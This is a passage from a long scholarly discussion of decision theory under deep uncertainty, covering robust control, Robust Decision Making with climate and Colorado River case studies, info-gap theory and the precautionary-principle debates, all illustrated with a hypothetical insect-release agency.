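The theory does not determine whether λ should be 150 or 15,000. λ is on the same scale as utility, so if the agency doubled every value in its table, it would also have to double λ to keep making the same choices.

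Economists faced a version of this problem when they tried to explain why shares had earned so much more than safe bonds. *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture from QuantEcon, describes how Thomas Tallarini could match the record only by giving investors a risk-aversion coefficient of around 50 or 75, depending on how he modelled consumption growth. Robert Lucas objected that nobody had found coefficients of 50 or 100 in people's choices of portfolios or insurance deductibles. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent answered in 2009 that Tallarini's investors might have moderate doubts about their model of consumption rather than an intense dislike of risk. With a single reference model, both explanations lead to the same formula and the same choices, so one cannot tell from people's choices which is true.

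To judge how much doubt is reasonable, Hansen, Sargent and Wang, in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, use detection-error probabilities. The method works roughly like this:

1. Pick a trial value of λ and find the worst-case model that it produces.
2. Simulate many data sets as long as the real one, half from the reference model and half from the worst-case model.
3. Use a statistical test to guess which model produced each data set, and count the wrong guesses.
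4. If the test is nearly always right, the real data would already have exposed the worst-case model, so λ is too low.

*Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time* (2011) extends the idea to models in which time is continuous rather than divided into steps. QuantEcon's example has 235 periods of data, but the insect agency has no observations. The test would therefore be wrong half the time at any λ, so the method cannot rule out even an extreme level of fear.

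It can still help to translate λ into the number of pilots needed to tell two models apart. At λ = 1,000, the pilot's worst case is a 3.45% chance of harm instead of the rival model's 2%. Telling those apart with an average error rate of 10% would take roughly 800 pilots. At λ = 187, the worst case is 29%, and about ten pilots would be enough. *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing* builds a method on this idea. The analyst imagines a test at some future date, fixes how often it may reject a sound model or keep an unsound one, and includes every alternative that the test would probably miss. An agency that imagined ten pilots would be close to indifferent between a pilot and declining, while one that imagined 800 would clearly prefer the pilot. The number is still arbitrary, but officials can debate a number of pilots more easily than a value of λ.

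The agency might also want a different λ for each model. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) shows that a single λ is appropriate exactly when the decision maker is equally worried about every model being misspecified. Suppose the rival team worked in a hurry, so the agency sets λ to 1,000 for the main model but 150 for the rival. The pilot's lowest value is then −29.5, so the agency should decline. Distrusting the more pessimistic model has made the agency more cautious, which most people probably wouldn't expect.

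### Letting the evidence set the level of concern

When observations do accumulate, the level of fear can follow them. Lanzani studies someone who chooses repeatedly, averages over stated models and fears misspecification more when the models fit the record badly. His preferred rule is

concern = log-likelihood ratio ÷ (c × number of observations)

The log-likelihood ratio measures how much better the best unrestricted model fits past data than the best stated model does, and c is a positive constant. Concern is the inverse of λ, so a poor fit by the stated models raises concern and lowers λ.

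Lanzani uses a coin that lands heads 60% of the time to show why such a rule is needed. A gambler can bet 1 on heads, bet 1 on tails or stay out, and considers only two models, in which the chance of heads is 90% or 40%. The 40% model fits the record better, so a gambler who simply maximises expected utility ends up betting on tails and loses 0.2 a round on average, when staying out would lose nothing. Under Lanzani's rule, the concern never disappears, because the 40% model never matches the true 60%. If c is below 0.2, the concern is large enough to make the gambler stop betting.

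Lanzani wants a decision rule that, in the long run, does about as well as the best guaranteed payoff even if all the models are wrong, and leaves almost no regret if one of them is nearly right. He proves that his rule can do both if one stated model fits best whatever the person does and a technical condition holds. Rules that always react much more weakly or much more strongly to a poor fit fail in some problems. If behaviour settles down while the models are wrong, people who react weakly end up maximising expected utility on the best-fitting models, and people who react strongly end up preparing for the worst. People who use Lanzani's rule may never settle. For example, a central bank might follow a cautious policy that its models explain well, grow confident, try something bolder, and retreat when the results don't fit.

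Some evidence suggests that people discount models they have reason to doubt. Lanzani cites a study by Rees-Jones and Taubinsky in which about 40% of people believed in a simplified, linear version of a tax schedule, but 20% fewer acted on it. He takes this as consistent with his theory, though other explanations seem possible.

The rule helps the insect agency little before its first release, because there is no record for its models to fit. Both of Lanzani's goals also concern averages over many rounds, but later successes would not undo a catastrophe. A long harmless record would lower the agency's concern even if its models left out a rare disaster that had not happened yet.

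### What people pay to avoid misspecification

The card experiment by Aydogan and colleagues tested whether people treat misspecification as a separate problem. People might dislike the uncertain decks only because a draw in two steps is confusing, so the experimenters included a control in which the deck came at random from a pile split evenly between two compositions. The difference between people's attitudes to this pile and to one with unknown proportions measures their aversion to ambiguity. The further difference when the pile might also contain decks with other compositions measures their aversion to misspecification.

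For each gamble, students made twelve choices between the €20 draw and a sure amount from €0 to €20. One choice, sealed in envelopes before the session, determined their pay. Students picked the winning colour, and a collaborator who was not in the room had prepared the decks, so nobody could easily rig the game against them. Unknown extra decks were as likely to help as to hurt, so a person who maximises expected utility should have paid nothing to avoid them. Students gave up €0.50 on average to avoid them when the stated decks were all black or all red, and €0.37 when they were 25% or 75% black. The evidence for the smaller figure was fairly weak.

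About 72% of the students made choices that fitted a distinction between the layers of uncertainty, and about 20% fitted expected utility. The rest reacted only to the two-step format. The experimenters repeated the test with 84 actuaries at a congress in Berlin, for a prize of €200 that one in ten had a chance to win, and with 740 students online who each saw only one type of two-step gamble. To avoid ambiguity and misspecification together, the actuaries gave up 13.1% of their expected payoff and the online group 11.2%, compared with 10.5% in the original experiment. (The separate student averages do not add up to this total because each uses a slightly different set of valid answers.)

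Actuaries handled the two-step format better than the students but still paid to avoid the other layers, so confusion probably does not fully explain the result. The experiment is good evidence that the distinction matters to people, but it is a poor guide to λ for the insect because no participant could lose money or cause a catastrophe.

### Outcomes the penalty cannot reach

The opponent in the robust control game can make an outcome more likely only if the model already gives it some probability. If the model gives an outcome zero probability, any alternative that allows it has infinite relative entropy. Suppose the agency had only one model, and its experts had declared harm impossible. Release would be worth 100 at every λ, however much the agency feared that the model was wrong. If the experts had instead put the probability of harm at 0.1%, release would be worth −3,132 at λ = 1,000.

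When there are several structured models, an outcome counts if at least one of them gives it some probability. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues could also drop the axiom that imposes the infinite penalty, which would allow distances that reach further, but someone would then have to decide how far without a model to base the choice on. Neither using several models nor dropping the axiom would help with unawareness, because the calculation leaves out any outcome that nobody has listed.

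The obvious fix is to give every conceivable disaster a small probability, but this makes the results very sensitive to probabilities nobody can check. The pilot's worst outcome so far is −500, which assumes that containment holds. Suppose the agency adds a one in 100,000 chance that the insects escape and do the full damage of −10,000. The pilot's expected utility falls by only about 0.1, but at λ = 1,000 its value on the rival model drops from 45 to −162, so the agency should decline the pilot. If the chance of escape is instead one in a million, the value is 22 and the pilot should go ahead.

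## Testing plans against many possible futures

An agency that sets λ, its measure of trust in its models, at 1,000 should run the pilot if the chance of a full escape is below about one in 500,000, and decline it otherwise. The agency can calculate this break-even point without knowing the real chance. Around 2000, researchers at RAND developed Robust Decision Making, which uses computers to find such break-even points when dozens of quantities are uncertain at once.

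### How Robust Decision Making works

Planners had long prepared for an uncertain future by writing scenarios, but usually only two or three, because more would have been unmanageable. A computer can handle thousands. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Analysts build a simulation of the system, and decision makers choose some plans to compare and a measure of success.
2. The analysts give each uncertain input a plausible range instead of a single value.
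3. They run every plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of inputs. Each combination is one "future".
4. They search the results for the conditions in which each plan fails.
5. They revise the plans to cope with those conditions, look for new futures that would defeat the revised plans, and repeat.

Helgeson illustrates the search for failure conditions with a simplified study of Boston's reservoirs. The goal was at least a 95% chance of meeting the city's full demand for water in any year. The analysts modelled how that chance depends on average temperature and rainfall, then worked backwards to find the climates in which the existing reservoirs would miss the goal. On a chart, a line separated these "too dry" climates from the "wet enough" ones. Climate scientists then had to judge only how likely the climate is to cross the line, which is much easier than forecasting it in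 detail. However, the "too dry" category doesn't distinguish a slight shortfall from a ruinous one.

### A study of carbon taxes and subsidies

Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, asked whether governments that tax carbon emissions should also subsidise low-emission technology. In standard economic theory, the tax alone is more efficient unless markets fail. A subsidy could help if early buyers benefit others by bringing down the price or by showing how well the technology works.

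The simulation contains many producers, who differ in their tastes and in how much they dislike risk. Each producer chooses among energy technologies with high, medium or low emissions. Producers learn about a new technology by asking others who have used it, and its cost may fall as more of them adopt it.

The model has more than 40 inputs, many of them poorly known. Robalino and Lempert kept a combination of inputs only if the model reproduced current emissions and market shares and had new technologies take at least 20 years to grow from 1% to 50% of the market. A computer search found 1,611 combinations that met these conditions. All of them fitted the recent past, but the model's projected emissions over the next century ranged from about 1 billion to more than 30 billion tons a year.

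The study compared three policies, with built-in triggers for later change:

- **Tax only:** the tax starts at $100 per ton of carbon and rises by 5% a year, but drops back to $100 if the world economy stops growing.
- **Subsidy only:** the government pays 40% of the cost of low-emission technology. It stops when the technology has half the market, or if it has less than 20% after 15 years.
- **Both together.**

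Robalino and Lempert scored each policy by its regret, measured in the present value of world output from 1995 to 2045. They varied only five inputs, because varying all of them at once would have taken too long and produced results too complicated to interpret. They used the 1,611 combinations to find the four inputs that most affected the future market share of low-emission technology: how fast costs fall with use, how much producers learn from each other, how much their preferences differ, and how strongly they avoid risk. The fifth was the damage from climate change. They ran the policies over a grid of values for these five inputs and held the rest at their averages.

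The tax alone did best when costs barely fell with use, producers learned little from each other, and their preferences were similar. When the cost reductions, learning and differences in preferences were larger, the tax and subsidy together did best. The subsidy alone was never a viable policy. Robalino and Lempert then worked out what a government would have to believe to prefer each policy. Odds of about 1 to 2 that early adoption has important wider benefits were enough to favour the combination.

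Finally, they searched for exceptions at about 5,000 more points across all the inputs. The tax alone did better in a few further cases, such as when producers did not learn from each other or when energy costs had no effect on growth. At some other points, random variation between runs was too large to tell which policy did better. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still uses the tax and subsidy example to demonstrate the method.

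### Robust satisficing

People who use Robust Decision Making often recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing an option that does well enough across a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad state the rule precisely for someone who holds a set of probabilities:

score of an option = share of the set on which its expected utility meets a chosen threshold

The decision maker picks the option with the highest score. Suppose the insect agency considers every chance of harm from 0.1% to 2% and gives equal weight to equal stretches of that range. The scores depend heavily on the threshold:

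| Lowest acceptable expected utility | Release | Pilot | Decline | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 100% | 100% | pilot or decline |
| 40 | 26% | 100% | 0% | pilot |
| 80 | 5% | 0% | 0% | release |

With a threshold of 0, the pilot and declining tie. Mogensen and Thorstad would let the agency break such ties on other grounds, and the pilot has a higher expected utility than declining throughout the range. The result for a threshold of 80 is more worrying. Release meets that threshold on only a twentieth of the range, but no other option meets it anywhere, so an agency that aims this high chooses the most dangerous option.

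The rule also doesn't account for how badly a plan fails. A plan that narrowly misses the threshold on 10% of the range scores worse than one that leads to disaster on 5% of it. Anyone worried about catastrophe would need to set the threshold with that in mind or add a separate limit on the worst losses.

### Whether counting futures assumes probabilities

Robustness appeals to people largely because they distrust best guesses. A plan that works best under the agency's favourite estimate can be disastrous under most of the others that the evidence allows.

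But as Mogensen and Thorstad point out, saying that a plan fails on "most" estimates requires measuring the set of estimates, which looks very much like assigning them probabilities. If the agency treats all values between 0.1% and 2% as equally likely, they average 1.05%, and it has the single probability it was trying to avoid. The choice of measure also affects the scores. If analysts space their estimates so that each is a fixed multiple of the one before, release's score at a threshold of 40 rises from 26% to 59%. The evidence doesn't favour either spacing.

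Mogensen and Thorstad offer the possible reply that a measure over a set is a probability measure only if exactly one member of the set is true. If the whole set is the right response to limited evidence, as James Joyce holds, no single member is correct, and the share of the set on which a plan succeeds is not the probability of anything. They aren't sure how many people this will persuade, partly because writers on deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists.

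The reply doesn't work for analysts who count the futures in which a plan succeeds or fails without weighting them by probability, which is the more common practice. Exactly one future will happen, so giving each simulated future equal weight looks like treating them all as equally likely. If the insect is harmful in half of the agency's simulated futures, release will fail in half of them, although the chance of harm is 2% or less under both of the agency's models. Such counts can still help find a plan's weak points, but they are a poor basis for choosing between plans unless someone can defend the mix of futures.

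### Why "good enough" might beat "best"

A decision maker who wants robustness could instead use the domain criterion, which the management scientist Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. It selects the option that is best on the largest share of the set. The pilot is best on about 83% of the insect agency's range, so Starr's rule selects it without a threshold. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore ask why anyone should settle for an option that is only "good enough".

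Herbert Simon argued for satisficing on the grounds that searching takes effort, so people look through options one at a time and stop at the first acceptable one. This reasoning doesn't apply to the choice among plans in Robust Decision Making, because the decision maker already has them side by side.

Mogensen and Thorstad find a better argument in voting theory. They treat each probability in the set as a voter. Starr's rule then resembles plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each voter approves every acceptable candidate. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a policy that combines a carbon tax with a subsidy, and 40% prefer the tax alone. The combined policy wins under plurality voting. But if a second version with a larger subsidy is added and the 60% split evenly between the two, the tax alone wins with 40%. Under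 approval voting, most voters who like one version would approve both, so the second version would take little support from the first.

The insect agency could run into the same problem. Suppose it considers six slightly different designs for the pilot, and each is best on a different sixth of the range where pilots do best. Each design is then the best plan on about 14% of the whole range and release is best on 17%, so Starr's rule selects release. With a fixed threshold of 40, all six designs succeed across the whole range, and release still succeeds on 26% of it. This is a strong argument against Starr's rule, since an analyst can divide almost any plan into as many versions as they like.

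The argument works only if the threshold stays fixed when the options change. Practitioners usually define "good enough" by regret, as Robalino and Lempert did, and regret depends on which other options are available. If the agency accepts a regret of up to 50, the pilot succeeds on the whole range. If the triple release is added as an option, the pilot succeeds on only about 72% of the range, even though nobody would choose the triple release. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute threshold, which they also think suits catastrophes better. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would still be a catastrophe if people could no longer prevent it, even though no option would then involve any regret.

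They concede that this argument only requires approval voting to beat plurality voting, and that other methods might be better than both. Some of those methods have no threshold, so the case for "good enough" is incomplete.

### Info-gap theory

Info-gap decision theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, avoids counting altogether. It starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong that estimate could be before a plan fails:

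robustness of an option = largest distance from the best estimate within which the option always meets the requirement

Suppose the insect agency starts from its main model's estimate of a 0.1% chance of harm and requires an expected utility of at least 40. Release meets the requirement until the chance of harm reaches about 0.59%, so its robustness is 0.49 percentage points. The pilot meets it up to about 3.57%, a robustness of 3.47 points, so the agency should run the pilot. The agency doesn't need to assign a probability to any of the estimates. Ben-Haim warned that judging the likelihood of failure without enough information "would be deceptive and could be dangerous".

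The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap analysis explores only the area around a starting estimate, which is likely to be poor under severe uncertainty. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), he considers an unknown quantity that could be anywhere from 0 to 10, with a wild guess of 3. One plan might succeed at every value from 2.5 to 3.5, and another from 0 to 3.4. Info-gap analysis favours the first because it tolerates an error of 0.5 in either direction, while the second tolerates only 0.4, even though the second succeeds over more than three times as much of the range. The philosopher Jan Sprenger has similar doubts about relying on a single estimate, and adds that the result can depend on how distance is measured.

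Defenders of info-gap theory can point out that its search has no fixed limit. In 2003, Ben-Haim and a co-author described the horizon of uncertainty as "unknown and unbounded", so the search widens until the plan fails. This answers the charge that the method considers only small errors, but not Sniedovich's main point, because the search for each plan stops at its first failure and ignores everything beyond it.

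The objection matters little in the insect case. Both release and the pilot get steadily worse as the chance of harm rises, so the pilot remains acceptable at a higher chance of harm than release does, whichever estimate the agency starts from. The objection matters much more for systems such as the climate, where a plan may fail at moderate values of an uncertain quantity and succeed again at higher ones.

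### Errors shared by every future

None of these methods can reveal an error built into the simulation. All 1,611 combinations in the climate study, and the search for exceptions, used a single set of equations. In earlier work, Robalino and Lempert had made climate damage depend on current emissions instead of accumulated carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and the combined policy had done less well. The choice of equation therefore affected the result, but the climate study did not vary it. They also acknowledged that their account of learning, in which producers question each other at random, was "almost certainly a poor representation" of real networks. And because they counted output only up to 2045, a climate disaster in 2060 could not have lowered any policy's score.

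The insect agency could likewise simulate 10,000 combinations of breeding rate, lifespan and flying distance. If its simulation leaves out plant viruses, the simulated insect won't spread one in any run. 10,000 good results would then be weak evidence that release is safe, just as agreement among similar models would be.

A plan that copes with a wide range of known dangers might also cope with unknown ones. Mogensen and Thorstad mention this argument but aren't sure they accept it. It seems plausible for a city that keeps extra water in its reservoirs, since spare water helps in many kinds of emergency. It is much less plausible for the insect, because a wide safety margin on breeding rates gives no protection against a virus.

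### The Colorado River

A recent application concerns two large reservoirs on the Colorado River, Lake Powell and Lake Mead. The rules for operating them were due to expire in 2026, and scientists don't agree on how quickly the river will dry. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) describes how the bureau, the US agency that manages the reservoirs, compared its options in a draft published that January. ("DMDU" stands for decision making under deep uncertainty.)

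The bureau tested each option against 1,200 futures running from 2027 to 2060, which combined 400 possible sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs. It ranked the options by the share of futures in which they met goals such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet, which is 10 feet above the minimum level for generating power. The draft includes more than 100 such analyses, covering 17 subjects from water deliveries to fish and air quality.

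A program then searched for the flow conditions that best separated success from failure. One option, Supply Driven, was likely to let Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over any ten-year drought. The worst such drought on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. Officials can therefore expect this option to miss the goal unless the future is wetter than the recent past. They can conclude this without assigning a probability to any particular flow.

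The usefulness of such results still depends on the flows the bureau tested. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reports that some experts and water managers thought the draft's flow estimates did not account for future scarcity caused by climate change. If they are right, the percentages could make every option look safer than it is. The 11.9 million figure would be less affected, because it describes the conditions under which the option fails, not how often it fails.

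The method did change the options under consideration. The bureau put a version of the analysis online, and by November 2025, 791 people had registered to use it and had created 356 operating strategies. According to the bureau, the tool played a major part in shaping the shortage rules and Lake Powell releases in one of the draft's options. The final plan, which the Interior Department (2026) announced in August, sets up a ten-year framework for decisions, with detailed operating guidelines only for 2027 and 2028. That fits the method's emphasis on adaptable plans, but the testing may not be the reason, since the seven states that share the river had also failed to agree on a deal.

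It is much less clear whether such methods lead to better decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad note that existing evaluations cover how people use the tools and what they think of them, because the long-term results of the decisions aren't known yet. Evidence that traditional forecasting does badly under deep uncertainty doesn't show that these methods do better. Even in 2060, people will see only how the Colorado fared under the rules officials adopted, and will need simulations to judge the rejected options.

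## Setting limits on the risk of catastrophe

A plan can do well enough in 95% of the futures an agency tests and cause a catastrophe in the other 5%. Many treaties and regulations therefore deal with catastrophe separately, usually by appealing to the precautionary principle. People often mean different things by it, but each version calls for protective action against serious harm before the science is settled.

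### Four readings of the precautionary principle

The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. It forbids using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. In the release example, a company wanting to sell the insect could not demand approval merely because nobody had proved the insect harmful. But Principle 15 would not help the agency choose between running the pilot and declining. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, suspects that the principle is theoretically "nothing but a truism", because no reasonable rule would require full certainty before recommending a cost-effective measure.

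The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that the Wingspread Statement of 1998 makes a stronger claim. The statement calls for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect.

In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) distinguishes three roles the principle can play besides barring an excuse. As a rule of choice, it selects an option, such as declining to release the insect. As a rule of procedure, it governs how officials reach a decision. The Wingspread Statement, for instance, calls for an open process that examines every alternative, including doing nothing. As a rule of belief, it determines how much evidence people need before they accept that something is safe. An agency that adopted only the rule of belief could refuse to call the insect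 safe and still release it if the benefits were large enough.

Most of the theoretical objections concern the rule of choice. Even the philosopher Martin Peterson, who considers that rule incoherent, accepts that the principle may guide beliefs or procedures.

### Precautions carry risks too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's central objection, in *Au-delà du principe de précaution* (2010), is that the strongest versions of the principle forbid the very steps they require, because regulations create risks of their own. A rule against anything that might do serious harm would forbid the agency from releasing the insect. It would also forbid the agency from declining to release it, because farmers would then go on using a chemical whose long-term effects nobody has studied and which might be serious. The rule would forbid the pilot too, since the insects might escape.

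In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel describes a dilemma for the principle, which critics find trivial in its weak versions and incoherent in its strong ones. He rejects several ways out. Requiring a minimum of evidence before the principle applies doesn't help if the evidence for the precaution's side effects also meets that minimum. Another proposal is to judge a precaution only against the danger it addresses. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection would then not have to consider resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and serious harm just because the precaution causes it. Some defenders argue instead that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to prevent it. But a government that bans a product is also acting, so the duty not to cause harm would cover any harm from the ban.

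Steel's own answer is proportionality, which he divides into two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test.

The insect agency might adopt this version of the precautionary principle: "if there is scientific evidence that an option could cause a catastrophe, choose another". The rival model is such evidence against release. The pilot passes if a loss of 500 is not a catastrophe and nobody has evidence that the insects could escape. Declining passes if nobody has such evidence against the chemical. If the pilot passes, the agency should run it, because it gives up less benefit than declining. A rule that excluded any option with a "possible" catastrophe would probably exclude all three. Steel would avoid that version because he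 holds that the principle must not let uncertainty paralyse a decision.

This answers the charge of incoherence, but someone still has to choose which version to use. An official who counts a loss of 500 as a catastrophe would decline the pilot and be just as consistent as a colleague who ran it.

### When to plan for the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposes maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes, as the core of the principle, but only under restrictive conditions. Steel summarises them as follows:

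- Nobody knows anything about the probabilities of the outcomes.
- The precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe.
- The precaution costs very little.
- Every alternative to it might lead to catastrophe.

Steel objects that these conditions make the decision easy. Many rules that usually differ from maximin lead to the same choice here, so the core case gives little guidance for harder ones. In the release example, declining does not meet the conditions, because it gives up an expected 89.9 on the main model and the pilot also avoids catastrophe if containment holds.

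Gardiner's own wording is less strict about probabilities. It covers decision makers who "either lack, or have reason to sharply discount" information about them, and it adds that the outcomes must be realistic. *Maximin*, a later article by Sunstein, considers the rule a bad idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. He finds it attractive under four conditions:

1. The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
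2. They are highly improbable, but so bad that their expected cost may still justify eliminating them.
3. Regulators cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes.
4. The probability distribution may have a "fat tail", meaning that extreme outcomes are more probable than usual.

Under the first two conditions, ordinary cost–benefit analysis may already favour eliminating the worst case, so maximin adds little. Maximin makes more difference under the last two, where Sunstein warns that eliminating a danger may be very expensive or mean giving up enormous gains, including technological "miracles" whose probability is equally unknown.

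Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, suggests comparing options by alpha-maxmin, a weighted average of each option's best and worst expected utilities, because it guards against both disaster and missing a great benefit.

### Two plans with the same chance of catastrophe

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, tried to show that no version of the principle can be a reasonable rule for decisions with possible fatal outcomes. The first version he considers says that one option is better than another if it is less likely to cause a catastrophe, and that the two are equally good if they are equally likely to cause one.

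The conflict is easiest to see in a simplified proof from Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*. Here it is with two invented release plans and two ways in which things could go wrong:

| Plan | Insect is harmless (98%) | It spreads a virus (1.5%) | It displaces a pollinator (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | benefit | catastrophe | worse catastrophe |
| South | benefit | worse catastrophe | catastrophe |

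Each plan has a 2% chance of some catastrophe, so by the second clause they are equally good. But Peterson also assumes that, other things being equal, an option is better if its worse outcomes are less likely. The northern plan has a 0.5% chance of the worse catastrophe and the southern plan a 1.5% chance, so by this assumption the northern plan is better, which contradicts the second clause.

The first theorem is an argument against a careless wording of the principle, because a defender of precaution has little reason to keep the second clause. Neither the Rio Declaration nor the Wingspread Statement contains anything like it, and it has absurd consequences even when only one catastrophe is possible. Two plans that each had a 2% chance of causing that catastrophe would be equally good even if one cured malaria and the other achieved nothing. Stewart acknowledges that a defender might drop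 the clause and use other considerations to choose between equally risky options.

### Ignoring small differences in risk

Peterson's later, more careful version requires preferring the safer option only if the other is "sufficiently" more likely to cause an equally bad catastrophe and neither catastrophe has a negligible probability. Benefits can outweigh smaller differences in risk. Most defenders of the principle want some such allowance, since otherwise the slightest increase in risk would outweigh any benefit.

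Stefánsson proves that this allowance can lead to preferences that run in a circle. Suppose the agency lets a difference in risk of 0.5 percentage points or more settle the matter, and weighs smaller differences against benefits:

| Plan | Chance of catastrophe | Benefit if harmless |
|---|---|---|
| One region | 0.1% | 100 |
| Two regions | 0.4% | 200 |
| Three regions | 0.7% | 300 |

1. Two regions carry only 0.3 points more risk than one, and the agency judges the extra benefit worth it.
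2. It prefers three regions to two for the same reason.
3. Three regions carry 0.6 points more risk than one, so the agency must prefer one region to three.

This violates transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. An agency with these preferences might pay to move from one region to two, pay again to move to three, and then pay to return to one. The proof works for any cut-off, provided that small increases in risk can be worth accepting and that enough of them add up to a large increase.

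Peterson had assumed that benefits could exactly offset an increase in risk. Steel objected that people with only rough categories, such as "some evidence" and "strong evidence", cannot say when a benefit exactly offsets an increase in risk. Stefánsson's proof avoids this objection because it requires only that benefits can at least make up for certain increases in risk.

The agency could avoid this circularity by comparing every plan with the safest one available. It would then rule out the plan for three regions and choose the plan for two. But if someone withdrew the plan for one region, the plan for three would become acceptable and the agency would choose it. Removing a plan that the agency would not have chosen anyway would therefore change its decision. Minimax regret has the same defect.

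### Limits on each project

A fixed limit avoids this circularity. The agency could rule out any option with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe if another option stays within that limit, then weigh the costs and benefits of the remaining options. Stefánsson shows that this rule conflicts with a principle he calls sub-alternative dominance. If one plan is at least as good as another in every part, it should be at least as good overall. For example, someone who would rather live in Boston than Miami in every season should prefer to live in Boston all year.

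The principle applies only when the parts don't affect each other. A person may reasonably want a few drinks on any given evening but not want to drink every evening, because the harm builds up. Two chemicals may each be safe alone but dangerous together. Stefánsson's result holds even without such interactions.

Suppose 100 independent projects each have a 0.9% chance of catastrophe. Each is within the 1% limit, so a regulator who considers them one at a time can approve them all. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

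1 − 0.991^100 ≈ 60%

which is far above the limit. Taken as a single decision, the regulator should therefore reject the whole set in favour of doing nothing. Stefánsson draws a practical consequence: a regulator who wants to keep to the limit overall cannot judge each farm chemical when somebody applies to use it, but has to consider every chemical that anyone will ever propose.

One option is a risk budget. To keep the total risk from 100 projects below 1%, the regulator could limit each to about 0.01%. This works only if the regulator knows roughly how many projects to expect. The theorem would not apply to a limit that changed with each situation, but Stefánsson doubts that such a limit could give practical guidance without being arbitrary.

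Maximizing expected utility avoids this problem. If each project gains 100 when it succeeds and loses 10,000 when it fails, its expected utility is 99.1 − 90, or 9.1. If gains and losses add up across projects, all 100 together are worth 910. The projects are therefore approved both separately and together, despite a 60% chance of at least one catastrophe, which may not reassure anyone who wanted a limit on that risk. Someone who cares about the overall chance of catastrophe may prefer to give up sub-alternative dominance, and Stefánsson concedes that supporters of precaution might be able to accept its loss.

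The agency must also decide which estimate the limit applies to. Release meets a 1% limit on the main model, where the chance of harm is 0.1%, but breaks it on the rival, where the chance is 2%. A limit on the highest estimate therefore rules out release. A limit on the average allows release until the rival model has about a 47% chance of being correct, although the pilot has higher expected utility than release once that chance passes 17%. An official who treated everything within the limit as acceptable would then be less cautious than one who maximised expected utility. A limit on the average risk would add protection here only if it were below 0.42%, the average risk above which the pilot has higher expected utility.

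### Whether the theorems refute the principle

Boyer-Kassem raises three objections to Peterson's theorems. One is that the theorems assume a known list of possible outcomes, while some writers think precaution matters most when the list is incomplete. Those writers' examples include the link between "mad cow disease" and a fatal brain disease in humans. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, defends the theorems against all three objections. To the objection about incomplete lists, he replies that the theorems assume nothing about what the decision maker knows, only that someone with more information could rank the outcomes and their likelihoods. Stefánsson agrees that the framework does not model unawareness of possible outcomes, but points out that nobody has yet formulated a plausible and precise rule for such cases.

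Boyer-Kassem also describes a leaking nuclear plant that a repair team could fix in two ways. The first method could kill the team in one way, with a 3% chance (the numbers are invented). The second could kill it in five ways, each with a 1% chance, for a total of 5%. Peterson's later version compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option, 3% against 1%, so it favours the second method, which is more dangerous. If an analyst merges the five ways into one outcome, the same version favours the first method.

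Stefánsson answers that even Savage's standard theory can give different recommendations when people divide up the possibilities differently. He therefore applies the principle only to cases in which each option clearly has one possible catastrophe. If the principle fails even in these cases, any broader principle that implies it must also be wrong.

Boyer-Kassem's objection about values is more important. Peterson assumes that some increases in the chance of catastrophe are worth accepting for enough ordinary benefit. People who accept the precautionary principle may deny this, either because no benefit can compensate for a catastrophe or because the two have no common measure. In a second reply, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), Boyer-Kassem writes that such a person "is just being inconsistent with something she does not adhere to". On his view,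 the theorem shows where precaution departs from cost–benefit analysis. In *Comment* (2019), he also challenges the scope of Stefánsson's results, using the theory of how groups combine their members' judgements.

Stewart's extension makes this reply harder to defend. He allows for some likelihoods that cannot be compared, as under deep uncertainty. He also drops the assumption that a person can rank all options from better to worse, and asks only which ones are acceptable. Two options with incommensurable values can both be acceptable without being equally good. The premise about trade-offs can then be weakened to the claim that, in at least one pair of options, the one with a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe is still acceptable. Peterson's later version rules out any such pair, so it directly contradicts this premise.

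That makes the premise hard to reject. Stefánsson's example of a trade-off is artificial intelligence research, which most people endorse for benefits such as better medical diagnoses, even when they know scholars have warned of catastrophic risks. Anyone who finds even one large increase in catastrophic risk acceptable must give up the principle in this form. But Boyer-Kassem is right that a person who finds none acceptable has not contradicted themselves. Their position is extreme, but the theorem does not show that it is false.

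Decision-makers can also apply precaution and trade-offs one after the other. Stewart considers using E-admissibility to shortlist options and then maxmin expected utility to choose among them. In the insect example, this selects the pilot. The philosopher Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, so that people first avoid catastrophe and then maximise expected utility.

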